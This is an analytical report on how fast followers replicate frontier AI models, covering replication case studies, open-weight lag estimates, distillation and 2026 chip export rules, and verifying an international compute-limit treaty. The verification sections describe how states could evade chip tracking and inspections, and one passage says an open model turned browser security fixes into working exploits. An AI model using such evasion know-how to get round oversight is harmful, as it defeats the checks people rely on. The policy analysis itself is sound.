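Press reports often said that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for less than $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's V3 technical report, which multiplies 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report says this total excludes earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again counting only chip time.

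These runs cost about $5.9 million in total. In Denain and Wu's figures, final runs made up 12% to 23% of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its full compute bill for the project was about $25 million to $50 million. This estimate is rough because no comparable accounts exist for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek also needed a cluster. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the investment fund behind it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That equipment was for many projects over several years, so dividing the total by the number of models would be misleading. But a newcomer with $6 million could not have repeated what DeepSeek did, because it would have had no money for trials, failures, staff or data. Epoch AI also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

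### Smaller copies and complete recipes

Small groups reproduced parts of the new approach for very little money. In January 2025, researchers at Berkeley spent about $30 on computing to show that a 3-billion-parameter model could learn through reinforcement learning to check and correct its work in a number game. A group led from Stanford trained an existing Alibaba model on 1,000 problems paired with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the resulting model beat the preview version of o1 on some competition mathematics.

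These projects reproduced one effect of the method, not the whole system. Both started from models that Alibaba had trained at great expense, and the Stanford group also used reasoning generated by a stronger model.

Other developers have since built large models from scratch. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 shows what a well-funded non-profit can do with entirely public methods, though it did not aim to copy a particular model. Its largest version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, using roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a third of R1's compute and well under a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs. Olmo 3 performed very well for its size but did not approach the best closed models.

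Arcee, an American company with about 30 staff, released its first very large model, Trinity Large, in January 2026. Arcee says it trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips in 33 days and spent about $20 million on its whole series of models. The model uses 13 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Arcee compared it with open models from the previous year rather than with frontier models. A small new company can now train a model with several times GPT-3's compute, but by 2026 that was far too little compute to produce a leading model.

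### Attempts that nobody hears about

Groups that fail to reproduce a model have little reason to publish, so the known attempts probably make the task look easier than it is. Even well-known failures can be mistaken for successes. Five months after Leahy reported how poor his copy of GPT-2 was, Solaiman and colleagues still wrote that students in Munich and at Brown had replicated the model. Leahy himself might have believed he had succeeded if OpenAI had not helped him measure his copy's performance.

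A company can also drop a model without telling anyone. Meta had already announced Llama 4 Behemoth, so outsiders know that Meta held it back. A start-up that spent its money on an unstable training run might say only that it had decided to work on applications.

Other gaps in the record make reproduction look slower than it is. Many groups that could have copied GPT-3 never tried, because they doubted it was worth the money or could rent the original from OpenAI. If no group starts for two years, the lag will be more than two years even if the work takes only three months. Companies may also reproduce a system without announcing it, as Anthropic reportedly did with o1.

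Publication dates can make the lag look shorter or longer than it was. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper for nine. Counting from the GPT-3 paper leaves out the months in which only OpenAI knew about the model. Counting to the December 2021 Gopher paper would make DeepMind's lag 19 months instead of seven.

The known cases are also too few to give a reliable average. They are more useful for comparing groups that tried to reproduce the same system with different resources, such as the two sets of students who copied GPT-2, or EleutherAI and Meta.

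### What caused the delays

Knowing that something was possible helped most when a group already had the other inputs. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken about six months longer to discover a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. EleutherAI had the same information as DeepMind and acted on it within weeks, but lacked the chips.

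Every serious developer now knows what today's frontier models can do and roughly how their makers trained them, and a moratorium can't undo that. If the leaders stopped, a follower with a large cluster and experienced staff could probably still reach their level, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1. There is much less evidence on whether a follower could go further. DeepMind's Gopher did overtake GPT-3, but DeepMind was a leading laboratory with more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

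The table measures time from the first public announcement of the original system to the release of the copy. The last column gives the most likely main cause of delay or failure, which in several cases is a judgement rather than a measurement.

| Original and attempt | Who tried | Compute for the attempt | Time | Result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: Leahy | One undergraduate | Borrowed TPU cluster for about a week | 4 months | Much weaker; not released | Unpublished settings, inexperience |
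| GPT-2: OpenGPT-2 | Two master's students and their supervisors | Borrowed, worth about $50,000 | 6 months | Similar on most tests | Rebuilding the data |
| GPT-3: GPT-NeoX-20B | Volunteers | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, donated | 21 months | Weaker; stopped at 20 billion parameters | Chips, later staff and motive |
| GPT-3: OPT-175B | Meta, core team of 11 | 992 A100 chips for about two months | 23 months | Close on many tests, weaker on others | Late start, then unstable training |
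| GPT-3: BLOOM | Hugging Face and partners | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, state-funded | 26 months | Weaker in English | Access to chips, then design choices |
| AlphaFold 2: RoseTTAFold | University laboratory | 64 V100 chips for four weeks | 7 months | Good but clearly less accurate | Unpublished design details |
| AlphaFold 2: OpenFold | Academic-led group | Similar in scale to the original | 19 months | Matched | Waiting for the full method, then writing the training code |
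| o1: DeepSeek-R1 | Established company | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the base model | 4 months | Matched in mathematics, slightly behind in science | Knowing which approach would work |

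## Followers with less compute, and models with open weights: how far behind they are

The best models with open weights have recently been 3 to 10 months behind the best closed models, depending on the test. The strongest of them come from Chinese companies, which often have a tenth of the leaders' compute or less. Followers with so little compute can still be only months behind, because they learn from the leaders' models, methods improve, and their own compute grows. In late 2026 American companies and the US government tried to restrict the followers' access to stronger models and to chips.

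### What a download provides

A customer of a closed model sends requests to the owner's computers, and the owner can refuse them. Open weights remove that dependence. As the German broadcaster DW explains, companies can run a downloaded model on their own servers and fine-tune it (train it a little further for their own needs). Running a large model still takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which fill 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them.

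The weights are also useful to a developer who wants to train another model on this one's outputs. A developer who runs the model can see the full next-token probabilities that commercial services hide, and no provider can cut off access. The developer can also continue training from the weights instead of starting from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a later version, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone who downloads it gets the result of that computation free.

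The download doesn't include the training data, the training code or a record of what failed during development. Kimi K2.5's training compute was about 6% of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer who started from its weights would still have to supply nearly all the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A company that relies on downloading Kimi models stays up to date only while Moonshot keeps publishing them.

The lag of open models depends partly on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI released the open-weights model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, and it scored 9 points lower on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI could build a stronger model than the one it gave away, so the gap reflects its choice about what to release. Some followers don't release their weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the index in April 2026, two months after Anthropic's Claude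 Opus 4.6 scored 155.3. Meta has far more chips than the Chinese developers, and at that point it was closer to the frontier than they were.

### How many months

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compiles several measurements of the lag, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured it for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

| What the test covers | Date | Lag of open models |
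|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) |
| The same index | May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Cyber tests by AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber tests by Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

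The rise from three months to four on Epoch AI's index isn't good evidence that the gap is widening. Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results come in, so scores from the two dates are not comparable. In October 2025 it described the 7-point gap as similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the May 2026 table those two models are less than 3 points apart.

The gap also jumps whenever someone releases a model. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, 6.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed K2.6's score five months before K2.6 came out, but the margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the true lag could be much shorter or longer.

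The difference between public and private benchmarks is more informative. The figures in the table come from 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, meaning developers can't see the questions. For every five-point step in score on most of these tests, the lag is the time between the first closed model reaching that score and the first open model reaching it. On both kinds of test the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

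Open models probably look better on public tests because their developers train on similar questions, or on the questions themselves. If so, the lag measured on private tests is closer to the truth, and the lag on everyday work could be even longer. But private tests can also make Chinese models look worse than they are, because some testers keep their questions secret by running the models on other companies' servers, where faulty software can lower the scores.

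Cyber tests give an intermediate lag, of about 4 months on narrow tasks and 7 on longer ones. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer exercises. This fits the earlier point that imitating another model works less well for long tasks, though the evidence comes from only one model. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released during most of 2025, so followers seem to have gained ground in cyber capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the strongest open model in cyber capability at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

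All these figures give the age of the closed models that open models can match now. Open models may take more or less time to match today's frontier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. The length of such a lead can be measured only once an open model matches it.

The true lag is also longer than the published one if leaders delay releasing their best models. Epoch AI thinks the real figure may exceed four months for this reason, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of the May finding. For example, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 four months after it was announced, but OpenAI had reportedly kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months before the announcement. Followers have unreleased models too, so only the difference between the leaders' delay and the followers' delay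 adds to the lag.

### How a tenfold shortage becomes a lag of months

Suppose a leader reaches some capability using an amount of compute C, at a time when a follower has only C/R. Three things then help the follower:

- Distillation divides the compute it needs by d.
- Better methods divide the requirement by a every year.
- The follower's own compute grows by a factor of g every year.

After t years the follower needs C / (d × aᵗ) and has (C/R) × gᵗ. It reaches the capability when the two are equal, which gives

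lag = ln(R/d) / ln(a × g)

The table uses illustrative values. A d of 3 represents the several-fold gain that Epoch AI attributes to distillation, and an a of 3 is the older estimate of progress in methods. A g of 4 is close to the growth in compute for frontier training runs. Nobody has measured g for the Chinese developers as a group.

| Case | R | d | a | g | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation and growing compute | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 months |
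| Half the follower's chips lost | 20 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 months |
| No distillation | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 months |
| No growth in compute | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 months |
| No distillation and no growth | 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 25 months |

Because of the logarithms, even a very large compute shortage causes a limited lag. With the values in the first row, a hundredfold gap would give a lag of 17 months, only about three times the lag from a tenfold gap. If leader and follower both increase their compute fourfold a year, R stays at 10 and the lag stays at six months, although the difference in their number of chips grows every year. A steady lag therefore doesn't indicate that the follower is about to overtake the leader.

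If methods stopped improving and the follower's compute stopped growing, a × g in the formula would be 1 and the follower would never close the gap, unless distillation alone closed it. As long as methods keep improving or the follower's compute keeps growing, restrictions only delay the follower.

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 provide a rough check. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 11 times its figure for K2.5. Over that time, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 if efficiency improved threefold a year, or 2.3 if it improved sixfold. That leaves a factor of 5 to 7 unexplained. Distillation may account for much of it, but so may Moonshot's own methods, K2.5's slightly lower score or an error in the estimate for GPT-5.

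The formula leaves out the months it takes to train a model and to work out what the leader did. It may also count some progress twice, because the estimates of *a* already include some gains from distillation.

### Why Epoch AI thinks followers will stay behind

Epoch AI begins its argument by noting that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. It then asks whether invention, copying and distillation help followers more than they help leaders.

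Epoch AI expects the leaders to invent at least as fast as the followers, although scarcity might make followers more inventive. A company with few chips has a strong reason to try risky methods that save compute, while a leader has more to lose if an untested method ruins an enormous run. DeepSeek, which was in this position, developed a memory-saving form of attention and the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. But leaders can run more experiments, and they gain more from methods that work best at scale. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays between $100,000 and $200,000, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Two of the leaders, Google and OpenAI, were responsible for the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

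Leaders also copy followers, since they read what followers publish. Copying is slow, too. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version, and the leaders would advance in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu use a large share of their compute for experiments, which suggests that they still have to do their own research despite copying.

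Distillation is the only option that clearly favours followers, but Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that its benefit is less than tenfold. Epoch AI also expects leaders to benefit more from AI that speeds up research, because they can run more copies of better models. It doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. After that, the gap will depend on China's own chip production, smuggling and access to rented chips.

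Epoch AI's least certain conclusion is that followers cannot make up for having less compute even by combining all their options. Independent gains multiply, so copying and distillation could make up for a tenfold compute shortage if each gave the follower a 3.2-fold advantage. Nobody has measured the gain from copying, and Epoch AI does not rule out that a breakthrough could close the gap. The record so far supports its conclusion, however, because open models have stayed a few months behind the leading models on its index.

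### The case that small budgets converge

An opposing argument starts from diminishing returns. In 2025 Gundlach and other members of a research group at MIT argued that "meek" models, trained on a fixed budget, would eventually perform almost as well as frontier models on which companies spend more every year. Better chips and shared methods help both. If these improve by a factor of s a year, and spending at the frontier grows by a factor of i, the difference in loss after t years is

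ΔL = A × (sᵗ × C₀)^(−α) − A × ((i × s)ᵗ × C₀)^(−α)

Here C₀ is the effective compute both start with, and A and α come from the scaling law. Both terms shrink towards zero. Their difference grows at first, peaks and then disappears, however fast frontier spending rises.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026), Fogelson, Brown and colleagues from the same group examined whether this holds for other measures of performance. They call a measure meek if the gap between two developers always shrinks to zero, even when one developer's compute grows exponentially faster. Any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right, is meek. A measure without a limit is usually meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

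Whether followers converge can therefore depend on how people measure the same skill. Suppose a task consists of n steps and a model goes wrong at each step with probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time has about

n = 0.69 / ε

steps. In the invented example below, the leader's error rate falls a hundredfold and the follower's tenfold.

| | Error rate per step | Success on a ten-step task | Task length at 50% success |
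|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, at first | 0.1% | 99.0% | 690 steps |
| Follower, at first | 0.5% | 95.1% | 140 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | 69,000 steps |
| Follower, later | 0.05% | 99.5% | 1,400 steps |

The follower has almost caught up on short tasks, where the gap has fallen from 3.9 percentage points to 0.5, but the leader's advantage in task length has grown from fivefold to fiftyfold. Customers would hardly notice which model they had if they checked its work every few minutes, but they would need the leader's for a month of unattended work.

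Convergence can also be very slow. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. They acknowledge that frontier models may pull ahead before followers close in, and that leaders may keep some methods secret. A tiny advantage can be decisive when only rank matters, such as when a contract goes to the best model. Epoch AI's argument is mainly about who leads at a given time, so the two positions are compatible.

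Converging scores don't imply a shorter lag. Suppose better chips and methods together quadruple the effective compute a dollar buys each year, and frontier spending triples each year. The frontier's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, while that of a developer with a fixed budget grows fourfold. The fixed-budget developer takes about nine years to reach what the frontier reaches in five. The lag grows without limit, even as the two developers' scores on a bounded test converge. Actual followers have stayed only months behind because their budgets have not been fixed.

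The harm a model can do may depend more on whether it passes a fixed threshold of capability than on how it ranks against other models. Once a model can reliably guide someone through an attack, a better one may add little to the harm. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Closed models had been ahead of GLM-5.3 for months, but that did not protect those users from it. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that for capabilities of this kind, chip controls delay a restricted country but do not hold it back permanently.

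### Kimi K3 and its two sources of help

Events in the second half of 2026 came close to an experiment on what followers depend on. They began in July with Kimi K3, Moonshot's new leading model, which American officials said Moonshot had distilled from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. There is still little public evidence for that claim. According to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions, and the Commerce Department was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had illegal access to American chips. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as defending open models while accusing Chinese companies of theft.

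Chips outside China seem to have been at least as important to Kimi K3 as any distillation. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips overseas were decisive in developing K3. Chinese companies could rent them abroad without importing any. K3 was still well behind US frontier models in at least one field. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did poorly at exploiting software flaws and suggests distillation as a possible reason.

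Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against distillation in October, and by late November OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting off Moonshot's access to their models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. The replacements may be weaker or less suitable, but Moonshot evidently still had models to distill.

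The US rule on overseas computing took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said it was meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Linked data centres count as one.

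The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. That many chips, running at a third of their top speed, would need about nine months for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, leaving none free for experiments. A company could rent smaller numbers of chips in several unconnected places, which would be fine for experiments but awkward for one large run.

### Delays that have happened and delays that people expect

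Z.ai had planned to release its next model, GLM-5.5, in November. Cornelißen, citing Reuters and The Information, reports that insiders said the company was aiming for the end of the year instead. This delay of about a month is the only one in these reports that had already happened.

The other figures are forecasts. The new restrictions could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the time between its leading models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models in general could lag by up to nine months.

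If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, and each was as close to the frontier at release as before, its average lag would grow by only about three months, though the lag just before a release would grow by up to six. Less compute would probably also leave each model further behind when it came out.

Z.ai probably did not miss its November date because it lost chips. The rule was only days old, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, though some suppliers may have withdrawn early. The safeguards against distillation are a more plausible cause because they had been in place for longer, but AI companies often miss release dates for ordinary reasons. The forecasts for 2027, however, depend mostly on compute. In the illustration above, a follower's lag grows from six months to nine if it loses half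 its chips, and to eleven if it loses distillation.

The months after February should make it easier to tell whether a shortage of chips or the loss of the strongest teacher models matters more. If Moonshot has found adequate teacher models at Google and Meta and still falls further behind, the chip shortage is the more likely cause. If a developer keeps its rented chips under licence and falls behind anyway, the loss of the strongest teacher models probably matters more.

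## Whether a limit on compute can be verified

The argument that inspectors could check a halt by watching chips has four premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips.
2. Few factories make these chips, and their owners keep them in buildings that inspectors can find.
3. Inspectors can check what the chips are doing.
4. Nothing else can make up for the chips while the halt lasts.

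Frontier training today depends on large, visible sites. Checks on what their chips are doing are much less mature, and better training methods would gradually let small sites do the work of large ones.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that relies on these premises. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much more intelligent than people would probably cause human extinction. Scher later used the draft as the starting point for his study of research restrictions.

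| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, inspectors on site and methods from an approved list |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored site |

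Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies could keep running existing models, and the technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

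The ban starts at about a hundredth of the compute used in today's largest training runs, so it would stop leaders from advancing and followers from repeating the runs that produced today's models. Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many have open weights, so the draft only limits how much further anyone may train them.

### How many chips a breach takes

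The table converts the limits into chip time. The conversion is based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that an H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The power figures leave out cooling and other equipment.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Power used by the chips | When authorities should have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
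| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 70 megawatts | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 7 megawatts | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 700 kilowatts | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | 70 kilowatts | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 11 kilowatts | Year 2 |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a reasonable time takes around 10,000 chips, so the premise that frontier training needs many chips holds for now. The premise is much weaker at the draft's own limit, which 100 chips could reach in four months. The last column also conflicts with the treaty text, because Scher and colleagues' timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters, while the treaty requires countries to register everything within 120 days.

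Critics of compute limits object that counting operations misses some ways of making a model more capable. A developer can improve a finished model by training it further, and the draft has a separate, lower limit for that. Better prompts and more time to answer can also improve a model, but they don't change the weights, so the limits don't cover them. The technical body would test new models to see whether the limits were still low enough, but it would learn of a dangerous improvement only after someone had made it.

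Another objection is that developers could spread training over many sites, leaving no single large one to find. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this one of the main difficulties, because inspectors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. The draft would count chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, much as the US rule of November 2026 does with linked data centres. It would also ban research on decentralised training. These provisions would make such training illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it.

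### Chip factories, power lines and satellite images

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants have the type of production line that makes most AI chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so the draft needs its cooperation.

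Inspectors at these plants could follow each new chip from production to a declared site. The draft would halt AI chip production at any plant where inspectors could not do this. Chips already sold are harder to track. Authorities would compare manufacturers' sales records with the register, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The range is so wide that sales records alone could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 chips.

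Power use can help reveal large data centers. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Such a site needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellite images would show the digging. Substations and high heat output are other signs of a large site.

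Aluminium smelters and large data centres use comparable amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit smelters to check that none has become a data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Satellites and power records would do little to reveal a cluster of 16 chips, which uses as much electricity as 16 homes.

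Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking both chips and buildings but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Neither is enough alone, because power records can't reveal a group of small sites and sales records don't show where a smuggled chip ended up.

### Checking declared sites

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of inspectors into four questions:

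- Did the owner report truthfully what the chips did?
- Did the reported work follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips also do work that the owner left out?
- Are there any undeclared sites?

A violator will choose the deception that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch three kinds of cheating 95% of the time and the fourth 40% of the time, the system is only about 40% reliable. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of checks, each of which could eventually answer all four questions on its own.

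| Layer | How it works | State in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and keep records of their work | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development; some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much the chips worked, and a trusted computer repeats samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
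| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches through protected channels | Nearly ready, effectiveness uncertain |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The simplest check is to visit a declared site, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if countries let inspectors in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear facilities. Cameras can show that chips have stayed where they are, but not whether they are training a model or running one for customers.

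Inspectors could check a training run by asking the owner for its code, data and results and repeating small parts of it. They would need a computer that both countries trust not to leak the model, and building one is hard. Confidential Computing, a security feature in some recent chips, lets one party run tests on another's model without seeing it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic.

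Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips, since training moves far more data than serving customers does. When a model with 100 billion parameters is trained, the chips share a correction for each parameter at every step, which is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. A page of text for a customer takes a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside, which they think would need only minor changes to existing technology. The limit may be less effective against reinforcement learning, which spends much of its compute generating attempts at tasks and so looks more like serving customers. New methods could also reduce how much data the chips have to share.

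The checks must also account for nearly all the chips' time. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can explain 99% of a year's work. The remaining 1% equals 100 chips running all year, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 3% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run but three times the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors might therefore be able to rule out a new frontier-scale run but not a breach of the treaty.

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that takes thousands of chips several months. At the pace in the table above, 2,000 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, which is 15 times the draft's limit. The draft therefore also bans work smaller than the scheme was designed for, and their conclusion that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI doesn't extend to that smaller work.

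Another problem with the draft has grown since its publication. Scher and colleagues thought detecting the training of a new model was much easier than detecting dangerous uses of an existing one. They put less weight on detecting dangerous uses because models in August 2025 did not seem able to do much AI research. AI agents now do much of the research work at OpenAI, so inspectors would also need to know whether chips that appear to be serving customers are running AI agents that do research.

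### Searching for hidden sites

The owner of a hidden site won't answer questions, so inspectors have to start from outside evidence such as missing chips, unexplained power use or a report from someone who worked there. Under the draft, a suspected country must then admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the coalition's Executive Council, and each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

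However, the council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a surprise inspection, though according to Scher no member has ever requested one. The draft partly compensates for this veto by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body learns.

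Most of the more advanced checks were not ready when MIRI surveyed them. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip whose rough location can be verified by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Its digital key would have to stay secret, because anyone who extracted it could fake the location. They thought that one kind of secure monitoring device could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips, but that the great majority of the methods needed years of research. Until then, countries would depend mostly on visits, informants and spies.

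### How long until a small project catches up

During a halt, a hidden project is a follower with a fixed stock of chips. If the frontier model took R times as much compute as the project has, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor of *a* each year, the project catches up after t years, where

t = ln(R) / ln(a)

For a project with a thousandth of the frontier's compute, this gives about 6 years if efficiency rises threefold a year and about 26 years if it rises 1.3-fold. The 1.3-fold rate is an illustrative assumption for a halt that also suppresses most research.

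| Gain in efficiency each year | A hundredth of the compute | A thousandth | A thousandth, with a fourfold saving from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 18 years | 26 years | 21 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 17 years | 14 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| 6-fold | 3 years | 4 years | 3 years |

A thousandth is a realistic figure. If the frontier stops at 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousandth is 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about ten weeks. The draft forbids a run of that size without approval, but it lets anyone own 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

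Scale-dependent methods lengthen the wait because they save less compute at the project's small scale. The wait would be 7.5 years at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Cunningham and colleagues give for the frontier, and 17 years at their small-scale rate of 1.5-fold, which fits the project better.

One discovery could shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold. An equally large gain that worked at small scale would save the project less than two years if methods were otherwise improving threefold a year, but more than seven years if they were improving 1.3-fold. A single breakthrough would therefore save more time under a halt that slows ordinary research.

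The formula gives the time a follower needs to reach the old frontier. Each tenfold increase in effective compute beyond that takes another 2 years at the threefold rate, or 9 years at the 1.3-fold rate.

Countries could respond by lowering the limits, which the draft allows. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes an international agency that could lower them to compensate for better algorithms. But the number of chips that inspectors can ignore would have to shrink too. If methods improved threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a tenth of one H100 after five years, which would bring ordinary home computers under the treaty. If they improved 1.3-fold a year, it would have to fall to about four H100s.

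Scher and colleagues accept this point and include limits on research for that reason. Baker and colleagues conclude that limiting compute cannot permanently stop people from developing a given capability. They see verification as a way to oversee the most capable models while countries prepare defences, and suggest that limits on chip production could give them more time.

### Why an agreement might stop working

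A check is useful only if it leaves time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, calculates how that time changes during a pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop capability research for three years. Both keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. Since quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, each country's capacity for research doubles every year.

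If the follower secretly resumes work, its capability grows each month by

own research + δ × (F − F_B)

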